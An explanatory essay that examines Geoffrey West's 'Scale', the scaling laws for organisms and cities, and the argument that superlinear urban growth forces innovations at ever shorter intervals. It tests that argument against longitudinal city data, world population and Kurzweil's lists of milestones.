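# Geoffrey West's "Scale" and the accelerating treadmill of innovation

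## The scaling laws behind the argument

*Scale* is a 2017 book by the theoretical physicist Geoffrey West about how organisms, cities and companies change as they get bigger. West finds that many of their properties vary with size along simple mathematical curves. He uses the curve for cities to warn that economies built on cities grow faster than exponentially, and can keep doing so only if major innovations arrive at shorter and shorter intervals. West calls this an accelerating treadmill. The warning depends on these scaling laws, the first of which West took from biology.

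West founded the high energy physics group at Los Alamos National Laboratory in 1974 and turned to biology only in the mid-1990s, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *Geoffrey West awarded Los Alamos Medal* (2018). The institute, a New Mexico centre for research on complex systems, became his base, and he later served as its president. He worked there on organisms with the biologists James Brown and Brian Enquist, then on cities with a group that included the physicist Luís Bettencourt and the economist José Lobo. The book also moves from organisms to cities and companies, and ends with the question of whether modern growth can last. West (2011) explains in *Why Cities Keep Growing, Corporations and People Always Die* that complex systems allow at best a coarse theory of the average case, so he does not expect to predict them as precisely as planetary orbits.

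### What a doubling does

The laws all have the form Y = Y0·N^β, where N is the size of the system (body mass for an animal, population for a city), Y is the quantity of interest and Y0 is a constant. The scaling exponent β determines how Y changes with size. Doubling N multiplies Y by 2^β, whatever the starting size, so Y less than doubles when β is below 1 (sublinear scaling) and more than doubles when β is above 1 (superlinear scaling).

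Metabolic rate, the energy an animal uses per unit of time, scales with body mass with an exponent close to 3/4. Biologists call this Kleiber's law, after Max Kleiber, whose work on it dates from 1932. An animal twice as heavy as another uses 2^0.75 = 1.68 times the energy, so it uses 16% less per kilogram. In West's account, city infrastructure, such as roads and cables, scales with population with an exponent of about 0.85. A city with twice the people has 1.80 times as much infrastructure, or 10% less per resident. For wages, patents and other social output, the exponent is about 1.15, so a city with twice the people has 2^1.15 = 2.22 times as much, or 11% more per resident.

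With an exponent of 1.15, 1% more people go with 1.15% more output, so a doubling of population goes with 11% more output per head. In the book and in his talks, West usually gives 15% for both this gain and the saving on infrastructure. He and Bettencourt write in Scientific American's *Bigger Cities Do More with Less* that eight million people in one city typically produce about 15% more than the same people in two cities of four million. A gain of 15% would need β = 1.20. West's example about roads fits the smaller effect. He says that ten cities of 100,000 need 30 to 40% more road than one city of a million; an exponent of 0.85 gives 41%, while a saving of 15% at each doubling would give 72%. The error doesn't change the direction of either effect, but it grows over several doublings.

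### Organisms: the supply network

West's explanation of the 3/4 exponent starts with how bodies supply their cells. A large body has trillions of cells to feed, and evolution has produced branching networks to do this, like the one that runs from the aorta to the capillaries. In 1997 West, Brown and Enquist assumed that such networks reach every part of the body, end in units of fixed size (a whale's capillaries are much like a person's), and minimize the heart's work.

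*Physical Approaches to Metabolic Scaling in Living Systems* (Ilker, Hinczewski and colleagues, 2026) explains how the exponent arises. If all capillaries are alike, metabolic rate is proportional to their number. If n vessels join into one at each step from the capillaries towards the heart, the joined vessel must be n^(1/3) times as long as each branch for the network to fill space. In the larger vessels, minimising work makes its cross-section equal to the combined cross-section of its branches. Each level of the network therefore holds n^(1/3) times as much blood as the level below it. Summed over all levels, blood volume grows as the 4/3 power of the number of capillaries. Blood volume is also proportional to body mass, so mass grows as the 4/3 power of metabolic rate, and metabolic rate as the 3/4 power of mass.

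Two years later, in *The Fourth Dimension of Life* (1999), West, Brown and Enquist offered a version of the argument that doesn't depend on tubes. They argue that natural selection maximises the surface across which an organism exchanges energy and materials, while keeping internal distances short. A surface folded and branched as far as possible fills space and scales like a volume. If all the lengths in the network grow by a factor λ while its end units stay the same size, this surface grows as λ³ and the living volume as λ⁴, so the surface scales as the 3/4 power of the volume. They call such networks fractal-like, because the branching repeats at smaller and smaller scales, and say that this gives life a fourth dimension. The network can be "virtual", a hierarchy of flows with no tubes, so the argument can also cover single cells.

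Jayanth Banavar, a physicist with a rival theory, reviewed the book for Physics Today (2018) and found this part unconvincing. He objected that quarter-power scaling can arise without fractals and that West treats an open question as settled.

*A general basis for quarter-power scaling in animals* (Banavar, Moses and colleagues, 2010) provides the counterexample. James Brown, who developed the original theory with West, is a co-author. The paper's simplest network has no branches. Straight routes run from the heart to B small regions of tissue, each of which burns energy at the same fixed rate, so B also measures metabolic rate. Each route is about as long as the body, which scales as M^(1/3) for an animal of mass M. The amount of oxygen in transit is the number of routes times their length, divided by the speed of flow, and it can grow no faster than the body. If the speed is the same in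 all animals, B grows as M^(2/3). If larger animals move blood faster, the speed can rise at most in proportion to the width of one region, (M/B)^(1/3). The amount in transit then grows as B^(4/3), and B grows as M^(3/4). The exponent therefore cannot exceed 3/4, and a network can reach that limit without being fractal. Banavar and colleagues also found an inconsistency in the 1997 model, which holds the length of a capillary constant but also ties it to the width of a tissue region that grows with the animal.

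Brown, West and Enquist replied to earlier critics in *Yes, West, Brown and Enquist's model of allometric scaling* (2005), whose full title calls the model both mathematically correct and biologically relevant. In the same year, West and Brown stressed in *Constructing a Theory for Scaling and More* (2005) how much the theory predicts besides the one exponent. That is a fair defence of the theory's usefulness, but it doesn't show that fractal branching is necessary.

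The model also has trouble with the data it was built to explain. In *Sizing Up Allometric Scaling Theory*, Savage, Deeds and Fontana (2008) showed that it gives an exponent of exactly 3/4 only for infinitely large bodies. For finite bodies, it predicts that the exponent rises as animals get smaller, but Ilker and colleagues report that measurements on mammals show the reverse. They consider the explanation of metabolic scaling one of the great open questions of biology. So Banavar was right that West treated the question as settled too early. This does little damage to the treadmill argument, though, because it relies on the exponent for cities and makes no use of fractal blood vessels.

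### Size and the pace of life

An exponent below 1, whatever produces it, means that processes slow down as size increases. In animals, metabolic rate per gram of tissue falls as M^(−1/4), so each gram gets less energy per second and its processes take longer. In general, rates scale as N^(β−1) and the times that processes take scale as N^(1−β). Heart rate therefore falls as M^(−1/4) and lifespan lengthens as M^(1/4). Their product doesn't depend on size, so a small mammal and a large one should have about the same number of heartbeats in a lifetime.

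In his talk *The Universal Laws of Growth and Pace* (2017), West put that number at a billion, for a 2-gram shrew that lives 14 months and for a blue whale of 200 million grams that lives a century. The figures agree well with the law. The whale is a hundred million times heavier, the fourth root of that is 100, and a hundred shrew lifetimes make about 117 years. (Humans, at two billion beats, are an exception.)

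When β is above 1, the same formula gives the opposite result. Flows per head rise with size, and processes take less time. For β = 1.15, doubling the population should make social processes about 11% faster.

### Cities: the measured exponents

The main evidence for cities comes from *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities* (2007), by Bettencourt, Lobo, Dirk Helbing, Christian Kühnert and West, who was the senior author. They gathered data on whole urban systems and, where possible, defined a city as a single labour market made up of an urban core and the surrounding districts from which many people commute. They fitted one exponent to each quantity. The table gives a selection of these exponents, along with the change per head calculated from each when a city's population doubles.

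| Quantity | β | 95% interval | Cities | Per head, on doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New patents, US 2001 | 1.27 | 1.25–1.29 | 331 | +21% |
| GDP, EU 1999–2003 | 1.26 | 1.09–1.46 | 196 | +20% |
| New AIDS cases, US 2002–2003 | 1.23 | 1.18–1.29 | 93 | +17% |
| Serious crimes, US 2003 | 1.16 | 1.11–1.18 | 287 | +12% |
| GDP, China 2002 | 1.15 | 1.06–1.23 | 295 | +11% |
| Total wages, US 2002 | 1.12 | 1.09–1.13 | 361 | +9% |
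| Housing, US 1990 | 1.00 | 0.99–1.01 | 316 | none |
| Electrical cable, Germany 2002 | 0.87 | 0.82–0.92 | 380 | −9% |
| Road surface, Germany 2002 | 0.83 | 0.74–0.92 | 29 | −11% |
| Petrol stations, US 2001 | 0.77 | 0.74–0.81 | 318 | −15% |

Things that each person needs one of, such as a home, scale in proportion to population. Infrastructure has an exponent below 1, while quantities that arise from social interaction, including crime and disease, have exponents above 1. In the table, every interval for a social quantity lies entirely above 1.

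The evidence for a single universal exponent is weaker. West said in 2011 that social quantities all rise to the same degree, with β near 1.15, yet the confidence intervals for the exponents of American patents and American wages don't overlap. Bettencourt and colleagues were more careful and wrote that cities have "no simple analogue to the universal quarter-powers observed in biology". 1.15 is best read as a typical value in a range from about 1.1 to 1.3. These exponents are also cross-sectional, meaning they come from comparing many cities at one date, and a single city need not follow the same line as it grows.

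Walking speed is the most direct test of the pace of life. Using older measurements from cities around the world, Bettencourt and colleagues found that it rises with population with an exponent of 0.09 ± 0.02, or about 6% per doubling. They call this consistent with their prediction. The direction is right, but if social output has β between 1.1 and 1.3, rates should have exponents between 0.1 and 0.3, and the walking-speed exponent only just reaches the bottom of that range, given its uncertainty. They do not state in the main text how many cities they included in the fit.

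West attributes the superlinear exponents to social contact. He points out that people everywhere can sustain only a handful of close relationships, with weaker ties to colleagues and still weaker ones to the wider city. He believes this shared pattern makes cities in different countries scale alike. Contacts can multiply faster than people because the number of possible pairs grows roughly as the square of the population. But almost none of those pairs ever meet, and as IEEE Spectrum notes in a column on the book, the share of possible links that people use becomes vanishingly small as a network grows. That allows for an exponent well below 2, but it doesn't explain why the value should be near 1.15.

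Bettencourt (2013) calculated how a city's output should grow with its population. A person moving about a city covers some amount of space in a day and meets the people in it, so contacts per person are proportional to density, which is N/A for a city of N people and area A. Total output is then proportional to N²/A. If area grew in step with population, density would stay constant and output would grow linearly. But if the space that people share grows like infrastructure, as N^0.85, output grows as N²/N^0.85 = N^1.15. Larger cities therefore need less road per person and pay higher wages for the same reason, which is that their residents live closer together. Until then, Bettencourt wrote, the origin of these relations had "remained a mystery". The 2007 projections of urban growth had therefore used a measured exponent that nobody had yet derived.

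### Why companies die and cities rarely do

West had expected companies to behave like small cities, but in his group's data on publicly traded American firms, most measures scaled sublinearly, as they do in organisms. Sales rose in proportion to the number of employees while profits rose more slowly, so margins shrank with size. Fluctuations in these quantities grew in proportion to company size. West inferred that a large firm eventually faces a fluctuation too big for its profits to absorb. He called this speculative in 2011, but his argument depends on it, because sublinear scaling alone explains only why a company stops growing, not why it dies.

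West explains the numbers by a difference in variety. As a city grows, it adds new kinds of work and tolerates eccentrics. But once a company passes 50 to 100 employees, its range of activities starts to narrow, administration crowds out invention, and mavericks lose their jobs. "It's hard to kill a city," he told an audience in *Why Cities Keep on Growing, Corporations Always Die, and Life Gets Faster* (2011), "but easy to kill a company." Cities have survived nuclear bombs, while the average company lasts about ten years. That average somewhat overstates the contrast, because West also counts mergers as deaths, and being bought by a rival at a high price is hardly a failure.

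Roads and cables in cities also scale sublinearly, but West holds that wealth and innovation, which scale superlinearly, dominate urban growth. A larger city then has more output per head left over after maintenance, and it can use that surplus to grow further.

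## Why growth needs innovations at shorter and shorter intervals

Bettencourt and colleagues turned that surplus into an equation. Suppose a city produces resources Y each year, needs R a year to maintain each resident, and needs E to add one more. Whatever its N residents don't use for maintenance goes into growth:

Y = R·N + E·dN/dt

Here dN/dt is the number of people the city adds per year. Putting in Y = Y0·N^β and rearranging gives the growth equation:

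dN/dt = (Y0/E)·N^β − (R/E)·N

The first term is the growth that output could support if maintenance used none of it, and the second is the amount by which maintenance reduces that growth. All of the surplus goes into adding people. If residents used some of it to live better, R would be higher and the city would grow more slowly.

### Plateau, exponential growth or singularity

For any β other than 1, the equation has an exact solution:

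N(t)^(1−β) = Y0/R + [N(0)^(1−β) − Y0/R]·e^(−(1−β)Rt/E)

When β is below 1, output per head falls as the city grows, until it only just covers maintenance. The exponential term decays, and the population levels off at (Y0/R)^(1/(1−β)). The same equation, with body mass in place of population and an exponent of 3/4, describes how animals grow and then stop growing. Bettencourt and colleagues report excellent agreement with data. When β is 1, the surplus per head is the same at every size, so the city grows exponentially at a rate of (Y0 − R)/E.

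When β is above 1, output per head rises with a city's size, and so does the growth rate. If β is 1.15 and the city is so large that maintenance uses a negligible share of output, each doubling of the population takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes 10 years, the second takes 9.0 and the third 8.1, and infinitely many doublings fit into about 101 years. At that date the equation gives an infinite population, which is the finite-time singularity.

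Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, point out that a singularity follows if the growth rate rises with any positive power of population, however small. They don't expect a real population to reach it, but think singularities "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". West draws on their paper in *Scale*, as Banavar noted in his review, *An intriguing take on complexity*.

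A city with β above 1 can also shrink. Its output exceeds its maintenance, and it grows, only if its population is above (R/Y0)^(1/(β−1)). Below that threshold it loses people, which lowers output per head and makes the shortfall worse. Bettencourt and colleagues print this condition backwards in two places. *A Generalized Population Dynamics Model of a City* (Tan, 2016) states it correctly.

In the equation alone, a growing city stays above the threshold, so explaining collapse requires a further assumption. Bettencourt and colleagues add that the resources behind growth are finite. When they run short, Y0 falls or R rises, and the threshold can rise above the city's size. At β = 1.15, a 10% rise in R/Y0 raises the threshold by 89%.

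### How long one cycle can last

The critical time follows from the exact solution. If m is the share of output that maintenance uses at the start of the cycle, then

tc = −[E/((β−1)·R)]·ln(1 − m), with m = (R/Y0)·N(0)^(1−β)

When m is small, −ln(1 − m) is close to m, and the formula simplifies to

tc ≈ [E/((β−1)·Y0)]·N(0)^(1−β)

The 2007 paper mistakenly prints R where this formula has Y0. *The hypothesis of urban scaling* (Bettencourt, Lobo and Youn, 2013) gives the approximation with Y0. In either version, tc shrinks as N^(1−β), which the treadmill argument depends on, but the mistake affects the estimate of tc in years.

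Bettencourt and colleagues get that estimate by interpreting E/R as the time an average person takes to become productive, about 20 years. For a city of a million people, the printed formula with β = 1.1 gives 200 × 0.25, or 50 years, which is their figure. With β = 1.15 it gives 133 × 0.126, or 17 years, and with β = 1.2 it gives only 6 years. All three exponents are within the range of uncertainty, so the estimate could be anywhere from 6 to 50 years.

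Using R for Y0 also assumes that the two are equal, so that a person living alone would produce exactly what he or she consumes. With β = 1.15, a city of a million would use only 13% of its output for maintenance and grow by 35% a year. No city of that size grows so fast for long. If it grows by 2% a year instead, with E/R still at 20 years, maintenance must take 71% of output, and the full formula gives a critical time of 167 years. The paper's "a few decades" for a large city is therefore much too short at an ordinary growth rate.

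The dependence on size is weak too. At β = 1.15, a population a hundred times larger only halves tc in the simplified formula. (In the full formula the effect is somewhat stronger: for the city that grows by 2% a year, tc would fall from 167 years to 59.)

### The reset

In West's account, growth can continue if a major innovation starts a new cycle before the city gets too close to tc. The new cycle has new values of Y0, R and E and starts from the population the city has reached by then. Because this population is larger than at the start of the previous cycle, the new tc is shorter and the next innovation has to come sooner. Bettencourt and colleagues call this an accelerating treadmill and think it very likely applies to companies as well. They add that major innovations now arrive within a human lifetime, while natural selection takes far longer than that to produce anything comparable.

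This argument has a gap, because starting a new cycle does not by itself postpone the singularity. In the growth equation, future growth depends only on the current population and on Y0, R, E and β, so a reset can postpone the singularity only by changing at least one of those four parameters. Some innovations change them in the wrong direction. For example, one that only makes people more productive raises Y0, which brings the singularity closer. Postponing it requires a lower Y0 or β, or a higher E or R, and each of these changes slows growth at the moment of the reset.

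The length of the new cycle therefore depends on both population and the size of that slowdown. At β = 1.15, a hundredfold increase in population halves tc, but a reset that doubled E/Y0 would cancel that reduction. The intervals shrink as N^(1−β) only if E/Y0 changes little from one cycle to the next. Bettencourt and colleagues have a reason to hold E/R near 20 years, because people take about that long to grow up, but they have no similar reason to hold Y0 constant.

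The treadmill follows more directly if innovations raise a limit on resources without changing the growth curve. If each innovation lets the population grow another hundredfold before resources run short, then with β = 1.15 and negligible maintenance, each hundredfold increase takes half as long as the one before, so the next innovation is needed after half the previous interval. Innovations that raised the limit by more each time could slow this shortening of the intervals. Otherwise, innovations keep the city supplied until the singularity but don't delay it.

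### When shrinking intervals add up to a date

The two versions of the reset lead to different outcomes. If innovations only raise the limit on resources, the intervals between them shrink to zero at the original singularity. If they change the terms of growth, each cycle has its own singularity, later than the last, and the city need not reach any of them. The resets may still converge on some final date, but shorter and shorter intervals don't guarantee it.

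Suppose the first interval is 50 years and each one after it is half as long: 50, 25, 12.5, 6.25 and so on. The total is 99.9 years after ten intervals and never passes 100, so infinitely many innovations would be due within a century. Now let the nth interval be 50/n years: 50, 25, 16.7, 12.5 and so on. These also shrink towards zero, but their total passes 100 years at the fourth interval and reaches 259 after a hundred intervals and 374 after a thousand. It rises without limit, so there is no date by which infinitely many innovations are due.

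Which case applies to West's cycles depends on how much the population grows in each. If it grows by the same factor every time and tc shrinks as N^(1−β), each interval is a fixed fraction of the last and the total is finite. At β = 1.15, with tenfold growth per cycle, each interval is 71% as long as the one before, so if the first lasts 50 years, the whole series ends after 171 years. If every cycle adds the same number of people, the intervals shrink much more slowly. The 102nd would still be half as long as the first, and the total would grow without limit.

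Johansen and Sornette add oscillations to the accelerating curve. Each oscillation lasts a fixed fraction of the time the previous one did, so the whole series ends at a single critical time. This end date is built into their formula, whereas West's cycles have one only if population keeps multiplying.

### Whether superlinear growth must end in a singularity

The singularity also depends on modelling output with a power law. Shalizi (2011), in *Scaling and Hierarchy in Urban Economies*, tested that choice on output per head in 366 American metropolitan areas. He compared a power law with a logarithmic curve, where output per head keeps rising but ever more slowly, and a logistic curve, where it levels off. All three predicted a city's output per head to within about 26%. Predicting the same value for every city did almost as well, at 30%.

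The three curves are nearly the same over the range of real cities, but in the growth equation they lead to very different futures. If output per head levels off, total output becomes proportional to population and growth settles into an ordinary exponential. Bettencourt, Lobo and Youn worked out the logarithmic case, with output Y = C·N·ln(N/Nm), where C and Nm are constants. Writing B for maintenance per head and measuring resources so that E = 1, the growth equation becomes

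dN/dt = C·N·ln(N/Nm) − B·N

Dividing by N now gives a linear equation for the logarithm of the population, so the logarithm grows exponentially. The population therefore grows as an exponential of an exponential, which is faster than any ordinary exponential but still finite at every date. This curve is very hard to distinguish from the power-law one until shortly before the singularity.

The table shows how each curve affects the time between innovations if every innovation raises the limit on resources by the same factor. The intervals, which start at 50 years, illustrate the pattern for large cities.

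| Output of a large city | Growth | Years between innovations | Final date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, β above 1 | Singularity | 50, 25, 12.5, 6.25 … | After 100 years |
| Logarithmic, N·ln N | Double exponential | 50, 25, 16.7, 12.5 … | None |
| Proportional to N | Exponential | 50, 50, 50, 50 … | None |

So the treadmill accelerates under the logarithmic law too, but the innovations have no deadline. Bettencourt, Lobo and Youn use a different argument to reach a similar conclusion, that under both laws a city that starts larger takes less time to reach any given growth rate. Under the third law, innovations are still necessary, but they don't have to come any faster.

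They nevertheless prefer the power law, because the logarithmic one gives absurd results for small places, with zero output at a population of Nm and negative output below it. Fitted to American patents, the logarithmic law predicts no patents in towns of about 200 people. Fitted to murders in Brazilian metropolitan areas, it predicts none below a population of 14,454, although smaller municipalities do have murders. They also cite settlements of as few as ten people in ancient Mexico whose areas fit a power law. This is good evidence against using the logarithmic law for villages, but it has little bearing on the singularity, which depends on how output behaves in cities larger than any that exist. Output could follow a power law from ten people to ten million and still level off after that.

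Shalizi also analysed 133 cities with complete data. After he accounted for the share of output from four specialised sectors (information technology, finance, professional services and company management), city size had no detectable effect on output per head. If large cities are richer because they host specialists who serve a whole country, a city doesn't get richer just by adding people, and not every city can host such specialists. But the growth equation assumes that each city's output per head rises as the city grows.

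In the growth equation, maintenance is proportional to population, but Bettencourt and colleagues found that housing costs rise faster than population, roughly in line with wealth. Tan writes maintenance as R·N^α to allow for such effects. If α is larger than β, maintenance eventually catches up with output and the city stops growing, even if β is above 1.

Tan also considers a city that depends on one industry. Its output at first rises faster than its population, but then the market fills up and output levels off. The population stabilizes, and an innovation can restart growth by bringing in a new industry. This model sets no deadline for the next innovation. A city that fails to innovate stagnates, and it collapses only if its existing industry also becomes less profitable. Tan suggests that this happened to Detroit, which grew from 285,704 people in 1900 to 1,849,568 in 1950 as the car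 industry gathered there, and had shrunk to 713,777 by 2010.

### The time around the loop

Even a true power law produces a singularity only if growth feeds back into more growth without delay. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) studied this condition for AI systems that help build better AI systems. He uses the term "generation time" for how long one round of this feedback takes. If the generation time never falls below some minimum above zero, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so there is no singularity, however fast the gains grow.

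A singularity requires the generation time to approach zero quickly enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite time. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, and the halving intervals meet it while the 50/n ones don't. He illustrates it with an early model by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers double the speed of computers and thereby their own speed. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year and the one after that six months, so the singularity arrives after four years. The size of the gains matters far less than how quickly the generation time shrinks. Multiplying capability by 2^A in each round, where A is its current level, doesn't produce a singularity if the generation time shrinks only as 1/n, but adding just 1/n per round does if the generation time shrinks as 1/n^1.01.

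In a city, new residents increase output, which in turn leads to more residents. In the growth equation, each newcomer contributes immediately, although Bettencourt and colleagues allow 20 years for a person to become productive. Adult migrants shorten the delay, and Tan notes that faster-than-exponential growth requires migration because births alone can't sustain it. But moving and finding work still take time, and the world as a whole can't gain people through migration.

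West could reply with his claim that the pace of life rises with city size. If the time around the loop shrinks as N^(1−β) while the population N multiplies by at least a fixed factor each round, the loop meets Ord's condition. But every step in the loop would have to speed up without limit, and some steps, such as childhood, don't get shorter in a bigger city. At β = 1.15, the population must grow a hundredfold to halve the time around the loop.

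With a minimum generation time and β still at 1.15, growth would be doubly exponential, as it is under the logarithmic law. It would no longer become infinite at a finite date, as it does in West's argument. But if each innovation raised the limit on resources by the same factor, the intervals between innovations would still shrink towards zero, and would eventually be shorter than the time it takes to develop and spread a major innovation.

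## Whether cities and innovations follow the predicted pattern

Bettencourt and colleagues tested the predicted acceleration directly on one city, New York. They plotted its population growth rate and found a series of shorter and shorter spurts in which growth sped up, separated by brief slowdowns. For each spurt, they estimated a critical time, tc, and compared it with the city's population when the spurt began. Their formula for tc fits these estimates well if β is 1.09.

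One city can't settle much, though. The value of β, 1.09, came from the fit itself and lies at the bottom of the range measured for American wages, well below the exponent for patents. With that value, a hundredfold increase in population shortens tc by only about a third in the simplified formula, so a gentle downward trend across a few points is enough for a match. Waves of immigration could also produce such growth spurts, and the paper's main text doesn't link any of the spurts to an innovation. A city that grew once and then shrank, like Detroit, wouldn't count against the theory either, because West could say that it had failed to innovate. A real test would need many cities and innovations dated independently of their growth.

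### Comparing cities and following them

The growth equation describes how one city changes over time, so it needs a longitudinal exponent, measured by following a city as it grows. Bettencourt and colleagues instead used a cross-sectional exponent, measured by comparing cities of different sizes. They wrote that scaling relations predict what a city will be like, on average, as it gains or loses people, which is true only if small cities resemble earlier stages of large ones.

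Biologists make the same assumption with Kleiber's law. In *Urban scaling and the dynamics of individual cities*, Marquis and Barthelemy (2026) accept it in biology because bodies of all sizes face similar constraints on supplying their cells. They reject it for cities because cities differ in history, terrain and institutions.

Suppose a town of 100,000 people covers 100 square kilometres and a city of a million covers 500. Comparing the two gives an exponent of 0.70, as if places became denser as they grew. But if each keeps its own density as it grows, both have a longitudinal exponent of 1, and the town will cover 1,000 square kilometres when it reaches a million people.

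Marquis and Barthelemy found much the same in data on 19 cities. The cross-sectional exponent for built area is between 0.5 and 0.7, but the area of each city grew roughly linearly with its population. Some cities switched to a new and usually denser pattern of building, after which their area grew linearly with population again. Straight lines generally fit the individual cities better than power laws, whose exponents range from 0.5 to 1.8.

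The general relation between the two kinds of exponent is simple to state. Let x be the logarithm of a city's population, and let each city i follow ln Y = αi + βi·x around a given date. Then the cross-sectional exponent is

β = ⟨βi⟩ + Cov(x, αi)/Var(x) + Cov(x, (βi − ⟨βi⟩)·x)/Var(x)

where ⟨βi⟩ is the average longitudinal exponent. The middle term is the tendency of larger cities to sit on a higher or lower line, and the last term depends on how the slopes of those lines vary with size. The cross-sectional exponent equals the average longitudinal one only if these two terms vanish or cancel.

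This matters for the singularity because Bettencourt's theory, which predicts an exponent of 7/6 (about 1.17) for wages, assumes that shared space grows more slowly than population. If a city's area grows in proportion to its population instead, the exponent is 1 and growth is only exponential. Built area isn't quite the shared space in his derivation, so the data on 19 cities don't refute the theory, but they weaken the case for applying it to a single city as it grows.

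*Cross-sectional Urban Scaling Fails in Predicting Temporal Growth of Cities* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) tracked 275 Chinese cities from 2000 to 2016. Larger cities were denser at any one date, but nearly 60% of the cities, excluding extreme cases, became less dense as they grew because they added land faster than people.

| Quantity | Cities | Across cities | Within cities, mean | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
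| Built area | 19 | 0.5–0.7 | 1.06 | Marquis and Barthelemy |
| Built area | 275, China | 0.89 | 1.17 | Xu and colleagues |
| Road length | 275, China | 0.96 | 1.32 | Xu and colleagues |
| GDP | 275, China | 1.14 | 3.18 | Xu and colleagues |
| Traffic delay | 101, US | 1.29 | 2.41 | Xu and colleagues |
| Total wages | 363, US | 1.13 | 4–5 | Marquis and Barthelemy |

The figures for GDP and wages, taken literally, would bring the singularity much closer. Bettencourt has an answer, which Marquis and Barthelemy describe and dispute. In 2020 he and five co-authors pointed out that longitudinal exponents also include the effects of every trend unrelated to a city's size. If national conditions raise wages in all cities by a rate η each year, and one city's population grows at a rate γ, that city's longitudinal exponent is roughly the cross-sectional exponent plus η/γ. With η at 3% and a cross-sectional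 exponent of 1.13, the longitudinal exponent is 2.13 for a city that grows by 3% a year, 4.13 for one that grows by 1%, and 7.13 for one that grows by 0.5%, although size has the same effect in all three.

Marquis and Barthelemy object that the longitudinal and cross-sectional exponents agree only after one divides out a trend shared by the whole system of cities, so the agreement isn't a property of any single city. They also cite a study of more than 5,000 Brazilian cities. After the national trend was removed, the longitudinal exponents for GDP clustered around the cross-sectional one, but those for the length of water pipes didn't.

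Bettencourt seems to be right about wages. An exponent of 4 or 5 can't be the effect of size alone, and removing the national trend is a sensible way to look for that effect. But his answer creates a different problem for the treadmill. If a city's population grows by 1% a year and its longitudinal exponent is 4.5, its wages grow by 4.5%, 3.5 points more than its population. A size effect of 1.13 accounts for 0.13 of those points. Even if two points were inflation, size would explain less than a tenth of the rest.

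In the growth equation, Y0 is constant within a cycle, so output per head rises only with the city's size. In the American data, nearly all of the rise comes from changes in Y0 that cities share. Innovation may well drive those changes, but if so, it works more or less continuously across the country, and a growing city can benefit without first approaching a singularity.

### The shrinking gaps between innovations

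West's other evidence is the history of technology. Ouellette (2017), in *The one scale that rules them all*, reports West's examples from the book: thousands of years separated the Stone, Bronze and Iron Ages, but only two decades separated the computer age from the information age. Bettencourt and colleagues had already cited the growth of world population and the waves of technological change described by the inventor Ray Kurzweil as consistent with their prediction.

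The gaps between innovations in West's examples shrink far more than his equation predicts. They fall from 2,000 years to 20, a factor of 100. If tc shrinks as N^(1−β) with β = 1.15, population would have to increase about 20 trillion times to produce that fall. The world's population has grown perhaps three hundredfold since the start of the Bronze Age, enough to cut the interval to about 43% of its original length. The full formula gives a somewhat larger effect for a slow-growing city, but still far less than a hundredfold reduction. Something other than the scaling of cities must have caused most of the decline, such as writing, trade, science or changes in the terms of growth from one cycle to the next.

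According to Ouellette, West also forecast another major shift within 20 to 30 years of 2017. The gap between the information age and that shift would be longer than the two decades between the computer and information ages.

### World population

For most of recorded history, world population growth accelerated as a model with a singularity predicts. Johansen and Sornette note that the population took more than 1,600 years to double from 300 million, but only 39 years, from 1960 to 1999, to double from three billion to six billion. Their simplest fit corresponds to a growth equation with a β of about 1.5, well above the exponents that Bettencourt and colleagues measured in cities.

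The date of the singularity depends heavily on the curve fitted to the data. The simple fit to population puts it in 2078. After adding oscillations, Johansen and Sornette estimated 2052, give or take ten years, for both population and the economy. They also mention an analysis from forty years earlier that predicted 2026. It is now 2026, and population is growing by less than 1% a year.

Population growth had peaked at 2.1% a year around 1970, and the doubling from four to eight billion took 48 years, nine more than the doubling from three to six. Johansen and Sornette knew about the peak and interpreted it as the start of the change of regime they expect instead of a singularity. That is reasonable, but it means their model can accommodate both acceleration and slowdown. The slowdown fits West's account less well, because in his version a reset begins another accelerating cycle, whereas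 population growth has been slowing for more than half a century. He could reply that wealth has replaced population as the thing that grows, in which case the acceleration should appear in economic data instead.

### Kurzweil's milestones

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil plotted lists of major events, from the Big Bang to the Internet, in which the gaps between events shrink steadily towards the present. He used them, along with other trends, to argue that a technological singularity is coming, when technical progress becomes so fast that human life changes in ways no one can predict.

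Such lists have a selection problem, because people know the recent past in much more detail than the distant past. Suppose an event has to be bigger to be remembered for longer, so a historian picks events that are 1,000, 500, 250 and 125 years old. The gaps halve each time, shrinking toward zero at the historian's own date. Someone who picked events the same way in 1500 would have found the same acceleration, but leading up to 1500. Combining many lists evens out personal taste, but it doesn't remove this bias if all the lists were made in the same period.

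The physicist Theodore Modis compiled the 28 milestones behind Kurzweil's plots from thirteen sources, but he draws the opposite conclusion to Kurzweil's from them. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis (2024) assumes all the milestones are equally important and measures the complexity each one added as the inverse of the time until the next. He then fits two curves to the data: an exponential, which keeps rising, and a logistic curve, which peaks and then falls.

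The last five milestones are the Renaissance, the industrial revolution, a cluster around 1900 that includes electricity and the car, another around 1950 that includes the transistor and nuclear energy, and the Internet together with the human genome, which he dates to 1995. The gaps between them are 316, 123, 50 and 45 years.

| Next milestones | 29 | 30 | 31 | 32 | 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
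| Exponential fit | 2009 | 2015 | 2018 | 2020 | 2021 |
| Logistic fit | 2033 | 2078 | 2146 | 2270 | 2515 |

In the exponential fit, each gap between milestones is about 47% as long as the one before. The gaps therefore add up to a finite total, and every future milestone should have occurred by about 2021. Modis counts none since 1995. One could arguably be added, but there clearly weren't five events on the scale of the Internet by 2021, so the exponential extrapolation has failed.

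The evidence for his logistic curve is much weaker. By his own account, the two curves fit about equally well except at the latest point, where the exponential predicts a gap of about 29 years and the actual gap is 45. The case for a peak therefore depends mostly on one interval between two clusters whose dates are a matter of judgement. A constant gap of 45 to 50 years would fit the last two gaps just as well.

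### A steady pace since 1870

Several other sources point to a steady pace. The economic historian Brad DeLong, in *All That Is Solid Melts into Air*, estimates that roughly a fifth of the economy has been transformed every thirty years since 1870. He has also divided history into periods that mostly get shorter, from 1,500 years or more in antiquity to 170 years between 1700 and 1870, and then stay at 40 years. These round numbers are partly a convention, but his index of technology supports them. It rises about 2.3-fold from 1870 to 1910 and again from 1910 to 1950, as it would under ordinary exponential growth.

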